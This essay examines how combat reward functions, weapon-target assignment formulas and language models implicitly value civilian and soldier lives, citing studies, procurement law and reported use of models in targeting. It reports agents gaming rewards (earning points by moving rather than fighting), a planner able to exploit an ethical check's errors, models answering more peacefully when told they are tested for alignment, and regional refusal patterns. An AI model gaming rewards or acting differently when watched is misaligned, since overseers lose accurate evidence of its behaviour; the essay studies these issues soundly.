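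*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) tests a training method on this benchmark. It treats a reward as a weighted sum of events. The agents learn to predict how much of each event will follow from an action, so they can act on new weights without retraining. A planner built this way would let a commander raise the weight on friendly losses before a risky operation. The commander could do the same for civilian deaths only if the designers had included them among the events, because a weight can only be applied to an event the software has learned to predict.

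Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay*, scaled the whole reward by the strength of the surviving force. They used Atlatl, a simple combat simulator from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which units fight over a board of hexagons. Apart from a bonus at the end of the game, the agent's reward at each step is

$$\max(\Delta S,\,0) \times \frac{\text{current friendly strength}}{\text{original friendly strength}}$$

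where ΔS is the change in the game score. Damage to the enemy raises the score and damage to one's own side lowers it by the same amount, but a step can never earn less than zero. A step in which Blue inflicts 60 points of damage and suffers 60 earns nothing, and neither does one in which it suffers 160.

Losses therefore affect the score mostly through the fraction. If a force of four equal units loses one, it keeps only 75% of every later gain. That lowers its final score by 100 points if it would otherwise have gained 400 more, but by only 10 if it would have gained 40. The implied weight on a soldier's life therefore shrinks as the battle nears its end. Black and Darken partly addressed this problem with the final bonus of 25 points, which they found discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn.

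In Atlatl, controlling the city is worth 24 points per phase, or turn by one side. Holding it for just over four phases is worth as much as destroying a full-strength enemy unit. The score rewards control of the city but has no term for the people in it.

Several reward functions from 2026 use the same kinds of terms. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a study of cooperative air combat, adds points for each kill and subtracts them for each of the team's own deaths, with further points for winning or losing. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and subtracts 1,000 for defeat, with smaller rewards for a good firing position and for avoiding missiles. The victory reward is the same whether one aircraft survives or all of them do.

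### A price per soldier

In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point describes a newer US Army prototype that gives points for individual people. The tool is for leaders of small units who have a few hours to plan. It takes a mission from the map software that US forces already use, recreates it in a simulator and, in one mode, searches for a better plan. The test mission, "attack to destroy", pits a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy squad of the same size in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California.

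| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed | −5 |
| One enemy killed | +0.45 |
| One of its own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| A collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

Taken one at a time, a friendly soldier is worth about 1.1 enemy soldiers, but the bonus for destroying the whole enemy squad changes that ratio a great deal. Killing all ten enemies earns 4.5 points plus the bonus of 5, or 9.5 in all. If nine of the squad's own ten soldiers die in the process, the squad loses 4.5 points and still scores 5. Leaving movement aside, a squad that avoids the fight and loses nobody scores zero, which is less than a squad that wins with a single survivor. Some missions may justify such a victory, but a leader who read only the two per-soldier figures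 would not guess that the tool scores it above avoiding the fight.

The reward table penalises bumping into an obstacle but has no entry for residents, so killing one would carry no penalty. The scenario contains only the two squads.

### When small rewards outweigh deaths

Corbett's agents did not learn to fight well under any version of the training, and under four of the five they killed no enemies. In the highest-scoring version, they averaged 8.66 points per attempt although nobody on either side died. Without kills, they could earn points only by moving towards the enemy. An attempt can last 5,000 decisions, so at 0.002 points per decision, approaching can earn up to 10 points, more than the 9.5 for killing every enemy soldier. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a plan that was better than similar plans but far from the best. The size of the movement reward may explain why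 they settled on it.

The only version that killed anyone was one in which Corbett had removed the points for individual kills and losses. This single result could be chance, but it is no evidence that the two per-soldier weights were guiding the squad's behaviour.

The next version may not use those weights directly either. Corbett proposes, but has not tested, two methods that start the training from the leader's own plan. The first would imitate the plan and would not use the reward table in the same way, so the relative value of soldiers, enemies and civilians would be whatever the plan implied. The second would combine the plan with the table.

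A similar problem arose in a Swiss study of air combat, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), which trained some simulated aircraft to escape. At first the agents could only lose points, including 2 for being shot down. The researchers then added a reward of 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 km from an opponent. Twenty such steps would offset the penalty for being shot down, and an attempt could last 300 steps. With this reward, the agents did slightly worse at staying alive. The researchers concluded that an agent could collect enough points for distance to end with a positive total even after being destroyed.

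The weight of a penalty for a death therefore depends on everything else the agent can earn, and this applies to civilian deaths too. A penalty of half a point per civilian death would decide between the two TigerClaw plans, but it would not deter an agent that could earn more by taking a faster route.

### A penalty for shooting the wrong people

Selmonaj and colleagues also tested a penalty for friendly fire, which is about as close as published combat rewards come to a penalty for harming bystanders. An aircraft in their simulator earned between 1 and 2 points for shooting down an opponent. It lost 2 for being shot down, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for flying off the map. They chose these values partly to aid training. They set the map penalty high because they expected aircraft to leave the map rarely and wanted each exit to have a clear effect on the score. The larger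 penalty therefore does not mean that they considered leaving the map worse than losing a pilot.

In the test, both the shooter and the victim of friendly fire lost 2 points, which doubled the team's penalty for each incident. The researchers then ran 1,000 evaluation battles with two aircraft on each side. Friendly-fire incidents fell, but every other kind of event also fell slightly, and many more battles ended in a draw, which the researchers attributed to greater caution. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat performance, and kept the original reward.

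That was a reasonable choice for a study that aimed to win simulated dogfights. It also shows that, in practice, researchers set such a weight. The stronger penalty worked as intended, but the researchers dropped it because of its effect on their chosen measure of success. If they had ranked a draw without friendly fire above a win with it, the same results could have favoured the stronger penalty.

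A second agent in the study acts as commander and tells each aircraft whether to fight or flee. Its reward gives 1 point for a kill, takes 1 for a loss, and leaves out friendly fire. The aircraft it commands had already been trained with the 2-point penalty for friendly fire, so they still have some tendency to avoid shooting each other. But the commander's reward doesn't penalise orders for putting one friendly aircraft in another's line of fire.

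### Assigning weapons to targets

Much older planning software works without learning. Given a stock of weapons and a list of targets, it calculates which to fire at which. Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* traces this weapon-target assignment problem to a paper of 1958. A recent version by Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, states the standard form:

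$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_i a_i\Big(1-\prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{ij}\le D_j$$

Here a_i is the value of target i, and p_ij is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it. The planner has D_j weapons of type j and chooses x_ij, the number of them to fire at target i. The product is the chance that the target survives every weapon fired at it, so the bracket is the chance that it is destroyed.

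Most studies use the formula for missile defence, where the targets are incoming missiles. Civilians can then enter the formula through a_i, which depends on what each missile would destroy. Suppose one missile is heading for a barracks with 30 soldiers and another for a block of flats with 40 residents, and there is one interceptor, equally likely to stop either. If planners set the values at 60 for the barracks and 40 for the flats, which gives each soldier two points and each resident one, the interceptor protects the barracks.

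Other papers use the formula for attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) maximises the total value of the targets destroyed by at least one missile. The objective has no term for harm to people near those targets.

Norkin shows two ways to take account of the cost of weapons. A planner can subtract the cost from the score or cap it at a budget B. Either method works for civilians too. If c_ij is the number of civilian deaths expected from each weapon of type j fired at target i, the planner can subtract

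$$w_c\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

from the score, or add the limit

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}\le L$$

Suppose a target is worth 100 points, each missile has a 70% chance of destroying it, and each missile adds two expected civilian deaths.

| Missiles fired | Chance of destroying the target | Value added by the last missile | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | 91% | 21 | 4 |
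| 3 | 97.3% | 6.3 | 6 |

A penalty of 5 points per civilian death subtracts 10 points for each missile, so the planner fires only two. With a limit of six deaths instead of the penalty, it fires a third missile, which adds only 6.3 points.

Norkin also allows planners to demand a minimum chance of destroying a particular target. If they demand 95%, the software must fire three missiles however high the civilian penalty is. The algorithm in Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel's *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (2016) takes the desired effect on each target as given and looks for the assignment that achieves it with the least overkill and collateral damage. In the example, asking for 90% would lead to four expected deaths and asking for 95% to six. Whoever sets the percentage chooses between these outcomes, probably without seeing either death figure.

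Some optimisers still count only enemy losses. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) divides an army among several battles. Its main objective is to maximise total enemy losses, so a plan that destroys 101 enemy units and loses 90 friendly units beats one that destroys 100 and loses 10. The study also maximises the army's own survivors, but as a separate problem rather than as a second term in the same objective.

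### What a penalty and a limit do in practice

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a set of tasks in the shooting game Doom for testing methods for safer learning. It provides a direct comparison of a penalty with a limit. In one task, Collateral Damage, the agent stands still with a rocket launcher and must hit fast, distant enemies without harming the neutral characters who wander among them. Even a rocket that hits its target can hurt a neutral character standing beside the target.

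One agent's reward ignored harm to neutrals. A second had that harm deducted from its reward. A third had to keep average harm per attempt to about 5, using a method that adjusts the penalty until harm settles at the limit. Each table cell gives the reward for hitting enemies, before any deduction, followed by the harm to neutrals.

| Difficulty | Harm ignored | Penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
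| Level 1 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| Level 2 | 53.6 / 61.1 | 21.9 / 8.2 | 27.2 / 5.1 |
| Level 3 | 34.9 / 84.4 | 3.9 / 1.4 | 14.5 / 5.0 |

On level 1, the easiest, the penalty cut harm by 41% and left most of the reward intact. On level 3, the hardest, which had more neutrals and fewer enemies, it cut harm by 98% and the agent almost stopped hitting enemies. A penalty fixes how much each harm counts against the score, but the amount of harm still varies with the situation. A designer who tested the penalty only on level 3 would overestimate its safety on level 1. In war, the amount of harm would vary with the value of the target or the density of the population. In the TigerClaw example, a penalty of one point per civilian is enough to make the agent choose plan B. But if plan A destroyed seven units instead of five, it would score 60 before the penalty and 40 after it,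 and the agent would choose plan A again.

The limit had the opposite effect, keeping harm close to 5 at every level while the reward varied. Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid harm, yet this agent caused almost exactly as much as the limit allowed. The other methods they tested for keeping within a limit were less exact, and one averaged 7.1 on the first level. For TigerClaw, a limit of 10 civilian deaths would rule out plan A, while a limit of 20 would permit it.

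Designers can combine a penalty that discourages every death with a limit for when the mission is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. Both still depend on correct labels, which are easy to assign in Doom because neutrals and enemies are different kinds of monster.

### A separate legal check

A third design leaves the planner's objective unchanged and puts a checker between the planner and the weapon. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed such a checker, which he called an "ethical governor", in the late 2000s. It tests each proposed use of lethal force against rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any rule forbids it. If the attack passes, the governor searches for a weapon and a way of using it that limit civilian harm. More recently, Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers set out the legal tests and variables such a check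 would need and the structure of a hypothetical targeting system that would apply them.

The main advantage of a rule-based veto is that it blocks a plan however well the plan scores. If civilian harm only carries a penalty, an agent that earns points for kills may learn to accept the penalty when those points outweigh it. Lawyers can also examine the rules without understanding how the planner learned.

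A veto does not make the planner look for harmless plans, though, and a planner that searches hard will find the check's mistakes. Suppose a planner ranks its options by mission value alone, its 50 best plans are all unlawful, and the check wrongly passes 2% of unlawful plans. If the planner submits them in order until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that an unlawful plan gets through is

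$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

If it could submit only one plan, the chance would be 2%. A planner trained with the check in place could be even worse, because it could learn which kinds of unlawful plan the check misses. Adding a penalty for civilian harm to the planner's objective would help, because fewer of the plans it submitted would be unlawful.

The check also needs the same labels and casualty estimates as the planner. If both take them from one database, they will make the same mistakes. Someone also has to specify in the check how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, or have it refer doubtful cases to a person.

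The result can also depend on whether the check covers the whole plan or each attack. Suppose all 20 deaths in plan A come from the attack on the fifth Red unit. A check on the whole plan would weigh those deaths against five destroyed units and might approve it. A check on each attack, which the law requires, would weigh them against one unit. It could block that attack and allow the other four, which would effectively be plan B.

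### What an empty map shows

Researchers may leave civilian harm out of a reward function for reasons other than indifference. Selmonaj and colleagues simulate air combat in a flat, empty sky, where there are no civilians to count. Most of these studies were also designed to test a learning method, and used familiar rewards so that others could compare results.

The maps in TigerClaw, Atlatl and AGAMOTTO do include a city or a village, but a penalty for civilian deaths would change nothing until someone also put residents into the simulation, because the count of dead civilians would always be zero. Adding residents takes more work than adding a penalty, since the simulator has to represent where people live, when they flee and what weapons do to the buildings they shelter in. In Corbett's simulator, soldiers cannot yet enter a building or take cover in one.

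None of these systems is a fielded weapon. Black and Darken's agent scored higher than a simple scripted opponent on boards of up to five by five hexagons, but lower on boards of six by six and above. Corbett's tool would recommend a plan to a human leader, who would know whether the village was inhabited and could reject the plan. Ukraine's system of awarding points for kills already affects which units get drones.

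However, developers who reuse code tend to keep its rewards. Dabholkar and colleagues reused TigerClaw's 10-point weights on a second map, modelled on Fort Irwin in California, and dropped only the points for crossing the riverbed. Corbett intends AGAMOTTO to become part of the Army's next command system. If an agent has never encountered a civilian in training, its designers have no evidence of how it would plan around one, even if it performs well on the original map.

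Software can also make an omission harder to notice. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for air combat, adds up separately weighted reward terms and lets researchers inspect each one, so its weights are unusually easy to audit. But setting a weight to zero also stops the simulator from calculating that term. If a ground-combat planner worked the same way and its designers set the weight on civilian deaths to zero, it would stop counting the civilians its plans killed in simulation. Continuing to count them at zero weight would leave the planner's behaviour unchanged and let a reviewer see the number of deaths.

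## What language models have learned about whose lives matter

A language model has no reward table listing how many points a simulated soldier is worth. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then tune it on examples and on people's ratings of its answers. If an officer asks it to rank ten targets, the ranking still implies some trade-off between military gain and civilian deaths. That trade-off comes from the training text and the tuning, and perhaps nobody intended it.

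The text that language models learn from contains conflicting views about whose deaths matter. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that Reddit users, whose posts are one source of this text, are far from representative of the population. Tuning then adds the views of the people who rate the model's answers. Trhlik and colleagues argue that tuning mostly changes a model's style and leaves its earlier values largely intact. But tuning can change a model's choices when developers design it to do so. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with those votes from 73% to 91%.

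### Language models in the war with Iran

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead the geopolitics team at OpenAI, and Dorsey state in *Testing the Limits* that language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. This goes further than the New York Times account, in which Claude did not directly create targets. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that the US military also used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

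These accounts establish that language models took part in targeting, but not how much a model's ranking affected which targets US forces struck, or what instructions the models had about civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), says that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If so, the written objective is a count of targets, and the model's learned weights matter wherever that objective leaves it a choice.

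The military versions may also differ from the public ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI tuned for military planning. Tests of the public Llama 3 do not show what that tuning changed.

### Exchange rates from forced choices

Researchers can look for hidden weights by offering a model two outcomes and recording which one it picks. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first. They then gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

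$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

came as close as possible to the recorded choices. Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. If x's average is one unit higher and both spreads are 0.7, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, from each country X and fitted a curve to the resulting values:

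$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same value. If both curves have a slope a of 1 and Japan's b is 2.3 higher, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, because e^2.3 is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. GPT-4o's choices also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. In a comparison of religions, about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model's answers to direct questions may deny any such preference.

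These rates can't simply replace the weights in a planner's sum. On a logarithmic curve, saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much value as saving 200 instead of 100, but the sum gives every death the same weight. If two countries' slopes differ, the exchange rate between them also changes with the number of people.

### How far the rates depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the values were stable. They correlated strongly across seven languages and persisted despite typing errors, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated computer code. Some models answered "A" to every close question regardless of the order of the options, which the researchers treated as indifference.

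But the question asked which outcome was preferable without saying that the people in the other option would die. A rerun with the published code gave about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life under the original wording, and 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. The lead researcher replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, and that letting models reason before they answer brings the ratios much closer to one.

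Trhlik and colleagues tested whether models' choices between outcomes change with the task they are doing. They gave five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 outcomes that included saving lives in seven regions of the world. Each model made its choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, so saving a life still ranked above receiving money, but the exchange rates between outcomes did change. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, which is enough to turn a rate of two to one into about five to one. On average, the ranking within the human-life category was the least stable of the six categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to the task.

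None of those tasks was military, but other studies suggest that military wording would matter too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) asked OpenAI's models whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Changes to the prompt shifted the share of answers in favor of diverting it by 69 to 100 percentage points, and the study concludes that no version of the prompt is neutral. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' advice on high-stakes choices when the same options were described as gains and as losses. The recommendation changed in 56.5% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A casualty estimate can be worded either way, as "40 of the 50 residents will survive" or "10 of the 50 will die".

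A language model's apparent "Western bias" may reverse when researchers ask a different question. Trhlik and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which GPT-4o-mini favoured richer, Western countries, partly on subjective questions about their people and culture. The larger GPT-4o, however, ranked American lives below Pakistani ones. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the same problem for surveys of models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation*, since answers on a few issues may not predict answers on others.

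The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ranks countries by whether a model trusts them and would welcome their growing influence, not by how much it values their people's lives. A model could distrust a government and still weigh its citizens' deaths the same as anyone else's.

### Civilian and military deaths in a decision for war

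The comparison between soldiers and civilians is more relevant for planners. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The prompts set each of five facts about the war to "low" or "high", and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. In a second round, the prompt began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

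The table shows how much the rating moved when a fact changed from low to high. The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how widely a model's ratings spread. Success and domestic support raised willingness, and the other three facts lowered it.

| Fact | Without the extra sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
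| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

High civilian losses mattered about 2.5 times as much as high military losses in the first round and about seven times as much in the second. The ratio rose mainly because military losses mattered less, while the change for civilian losses was too small to distinguish from chance. Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, so an evaluator who announced the test would have seen a more peaceful model than one who did not.

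In *The Prompt War*, the 2025 study described earlier, heavy losses among the invading troops lowered the score more than heavy civilian losses did. Civilian losses had the larger effect in the newer models Chupilkin tested, but this may be due to the wording of Chupilkin's prompt, which doesn't specify whose soldiers would die. "High" losses also have no number attached, so the results can't be converted into a ratio of soldiers' lives to civilian lives.

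### Choosing targets in a simulated crisis

Drinkall tested target selection directly. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented nations in a 14-turn air conflict. Every turn, each nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

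| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp, so choosing one breaks the rule of distinction. A model that picked at random and used all 252 actions allowed in a simulation would have made about 42 civilian strikes. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets strongly but not reliably. They avoided dual-use targets much less.

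Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, based on three historical strikes. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. But this average can fall even as total harm grows. After one strike on the hospital, valued at 210, ten strikes on bridges would raise the total to 260 and lower the average to about 24.

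The simulation assigns no casualty value to military targets. A strike on a weapons factory counts as harmless however many workers or neighbours it would kill, and the results exclude enemy soldiers' deaths. The simulation can therefore show which protected places a model attacks, but not how many bystander deaths it would accept to hit a lawful target.

Regional bias was mostly absent or too small to detect. Region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 made 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 made 48% more in Eastern Europe. With only ten simulations per region, large differences could go undetected. A model that made no civilian strikes in ten simulations could plausibly still make them in as many as one simulation in four.

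Drinkall acknowledges that the list of available actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression. The study also has no human players for comparison, and all three models have since been replaced.

### Compliance with the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names removed. The researchers scored how often the actions the models recommended complied with the legal limits that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones between 31% and 38.5%.

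The small models matter because troops could run them offline on a laptop. Engineers often make such models faster by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. This cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Its tactical quality score also fell, but by a smaller proportion.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. The largest models mostly misjudged proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that identified the relevant limits more often also complied more often, which suggests that many violations came from overlooking a rule.

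Refusals varied by region. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Higher refusal rates were not associated with better compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%.

The scoring may be biased because three of the nine models under test also graded the answers, using checklists that military lawyers wrote. Two of those three came first and second. Majority voting limits any favouritism but doesn't rule it out, though favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap between large and small models.

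A compliance score also doesn't show how much weight a model gives to civilian lives. Li and colleagues score harm to civilians under compliance and the preservation of friendly forces under tactical quality, so neither score shows how many civilians a model would risk to save a soldier. Multiple-choice tests show even less. One question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) describes a strike expected to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, and a model can pick it without any view on whether 15 is excessive.

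### From a test to a deployed tool

The broad findings are the most likely to carry over to deployed systems. A small model that overlooks hospitals in a test will probably overlook them in the field, and the ordering of large and small models is too clear to be an accident of wording. The exchange rates are the least likely to carry over, because a deployed tool works with rules of engagement, casualty estimates and a fixed answer format, which change the context far more than a request for a news article does.

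The questionnaires also left out a comparison that an American planner has to make, between American soldiers and Iranian civilians. They compared people of different nationalities, but none of them were soldiers. If GPT-4o's rates did carry over, they might make the tool undervalue American soldiers, the opposite of the bias surveys find in the American public. No published test shows that this happens.

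Human approval removes some of the risk, but a skewed weight can affect the result even when every proposal looks acceptable. Suppose two targets are each worth 10 points, and one strike would kill four civilians from one group while the other would kill six from a second group. A model that subtracts 1 point for each death in the first group and 0.5 for each death in the second scores the strikes at 6 and 7, so it ranks the deadlier one first. If both fall below the casualty limit and officers have time for only one, they will approve the strike that kills two more people.

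A usable test would therefore look for the point where a recommendation changes. Testers could give the tool the earlier choice between an air strike and a raid, and raise the strike's civilian toll until the tool switches to the raid. They would then repeat the test, changing only the region, the civilians' nationality or the wording. If the tool now switched at twelve civilians instead of six, they would have found a bias and measured its size. The tool should run with its real instructions and data, and nothing in the prompt should reveal that it is being tested.

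The test should also include the officers who use the model. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators should examine the whole system: the model, its data and interface, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. They also discuss a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an exercise. That figure measures speed. A test would also have to count the civilians officers missed with and without the assistant.

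To show with 95% confidence that a tool proposes unlawful targets less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent cases with no failures. Even at a 1% rate, a tool that makes 1,000 proposals a day would propose ten unlawful targets daily. If reviewers catch 80% of them, two a day become strikes, and if haste lowers the catch rate to 50%, five a day become strikes.

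## What requirements, contracts and tests ask for

Even if a test shows that planning software undervalues some people's lives, the buyer has little ground to reject the software unless it fails a standard set in the contract. Officials write those standards early, often before anyone has built the system.

### From a need to an acceptance test

A purchase begins with a need, such as destroying enemy vehicles from farther away. Officers turn the need into requirements, which describe what the system must do. They set a threshold, the lowest value they will accept, for the most important requirements, which the US military calls key performance parameters. A programme that misses a threshold risks redesign or cancellation. The contract turns the parameters into specifications for the supplier, and acceptance tests check the finished product against them.

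Suppose an army wants a small missile that costs no more than $100,000 and has at least a 90% chance of destroying a light vehicle. Two suppliers make offers.

| | Missile A | Missile B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the vehicle | 92% | 91% |
| Price | $70,000 | $95,000 |
| Distance at which fragments endanger bystanders | 40 metres | 15 metres |

Both missiles meet the requirements, so if the army buys the cheaper one, it buys A, whose fragments endanger an area about seven times as large. The officers may have wanted to spare bystanders, and the tender may even mention it, but that doesn't help them choose between two bids that meet every threshold. A 20-metre limit in the requirements would have ruled out A.

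A threshold for one group can also take money away from another. Suppose a vehicle programme has $10 million left. Extra armour would prevent two deaths among the crews over the vehicles' service life, and better sights would prevent ten civilian deaths. If the vehicle still falls short of its threshold for crew protection, the managers must buy the armour. In the sum form, that is the better choice only if

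$$10\,w_c < 2\,w_o, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{w_o}{w_c} > 5$$

Managers who think that all lives count equally would have to make the same purchase.

Officials have some reason to find thresholds for civilian harm difficult, because the toll depends on where commanders use a weapon. A bomb that kills nobody in a desert may kill forty people in a city. But officials can set requirements for the things designers control, such as how far fragments fly, whether an operator can call off an attack while the weapon is in flight, or how often software mistakes a clinic for a barracks. The US Air Force applied this principle in the 2000s when it bought the Focused Lethality Munition, a version of its Small Diameter Bomb with a carbon-fibre case, which throws far fewer dangerous fragments than a steel one.

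Rare errors are also harder to test for than speed. An evaluator can time a program in an afternoon but may need thousands of test cases to show that it rarely mislabels protected sites.

### A mandatory parameter for soldiers

In 2004, as roadside bombs in Iraq were killing American soldiers in lightly armoured vehicles, Congress made troop protection a compulsory part of some requirements. The law, reproduced in a note in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, required the Pentagon to assess "warfighter survivability" when developing requirements for each covered system, and to include key performance parameters for force protection and survivability. It covered crewed systems, and equipment meant to help personnel survive, if the military expected to use them against asymmetric threats such as roadside bombs. The law set no figures for these parameters, so each programme had to choose its own.

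No equivalent requirement covered civilian harm. The 2004 law did not mention it, and the Joint Staff's manual for writing requirements, which put the law into practice, did not list it among the mandatory parameters. A programme could choose to set a limit on civilian harm, as a buyer of low-fragment bombs would, but did not have to.

The force protection parameter covered some civilians. AcqNotes' *Force Protection Key Performance Parameter*, a summary of the manual on a private website, describes its purpose as protecting "friendly personnel, military and civilian" from hostile actions. That would include a contractor riding in an army convoy, but probably not a resident of the town the convoy drives through. The definition also leaves out anyone the convoy's own guns might hit.

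Congress repealed the 2004 law in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, in a list of 60 miscellaneous provisions. In its report, reprinted in Wifcon's *Repeal of Certain Defense Acquisition Laws*, the House committee called the provisions out of date and said it was "not expressing a view on the merits" of the policies behind them. The Secretary of Defense could keep, change or drop the rule, and the Joint Staff kept it in the manual.

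The manual was part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the Joint Staff used to check the services' requirements. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reports that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the system ended on 20 August 2025. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), in a copy dated 7 November, gives the Joint Staff 120 days to rescind the system's instructions and manuals. Each service now decides its own requirements, and the Joint Staff validates only those it must by law.

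Only the manual had kept the rule in force after Congress repealed the law on force protection, so the rule ended with the manual. The services can still set a force protection parameter, and they have strong reasons to. But the memo also tells them to give their buyers more freedom to trade performance for faster delivery or lower cost, and armour is heavy, slow to develop and expensive. The reform could therefore leave soldiers less protected without making civilians any safer.

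### What the tests measure

Testing rules also favor soldiers. Under the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* (version current in August 2026), a major vehicle or weapon platform with features that protect its users may not go beyond limited early production until testers have fired realistic munitions at it and the Pentagon has reported the results to Congress. The tests must put the "primary emphasis" on "potential user casualties" and come early enough for engineers to correct the design.

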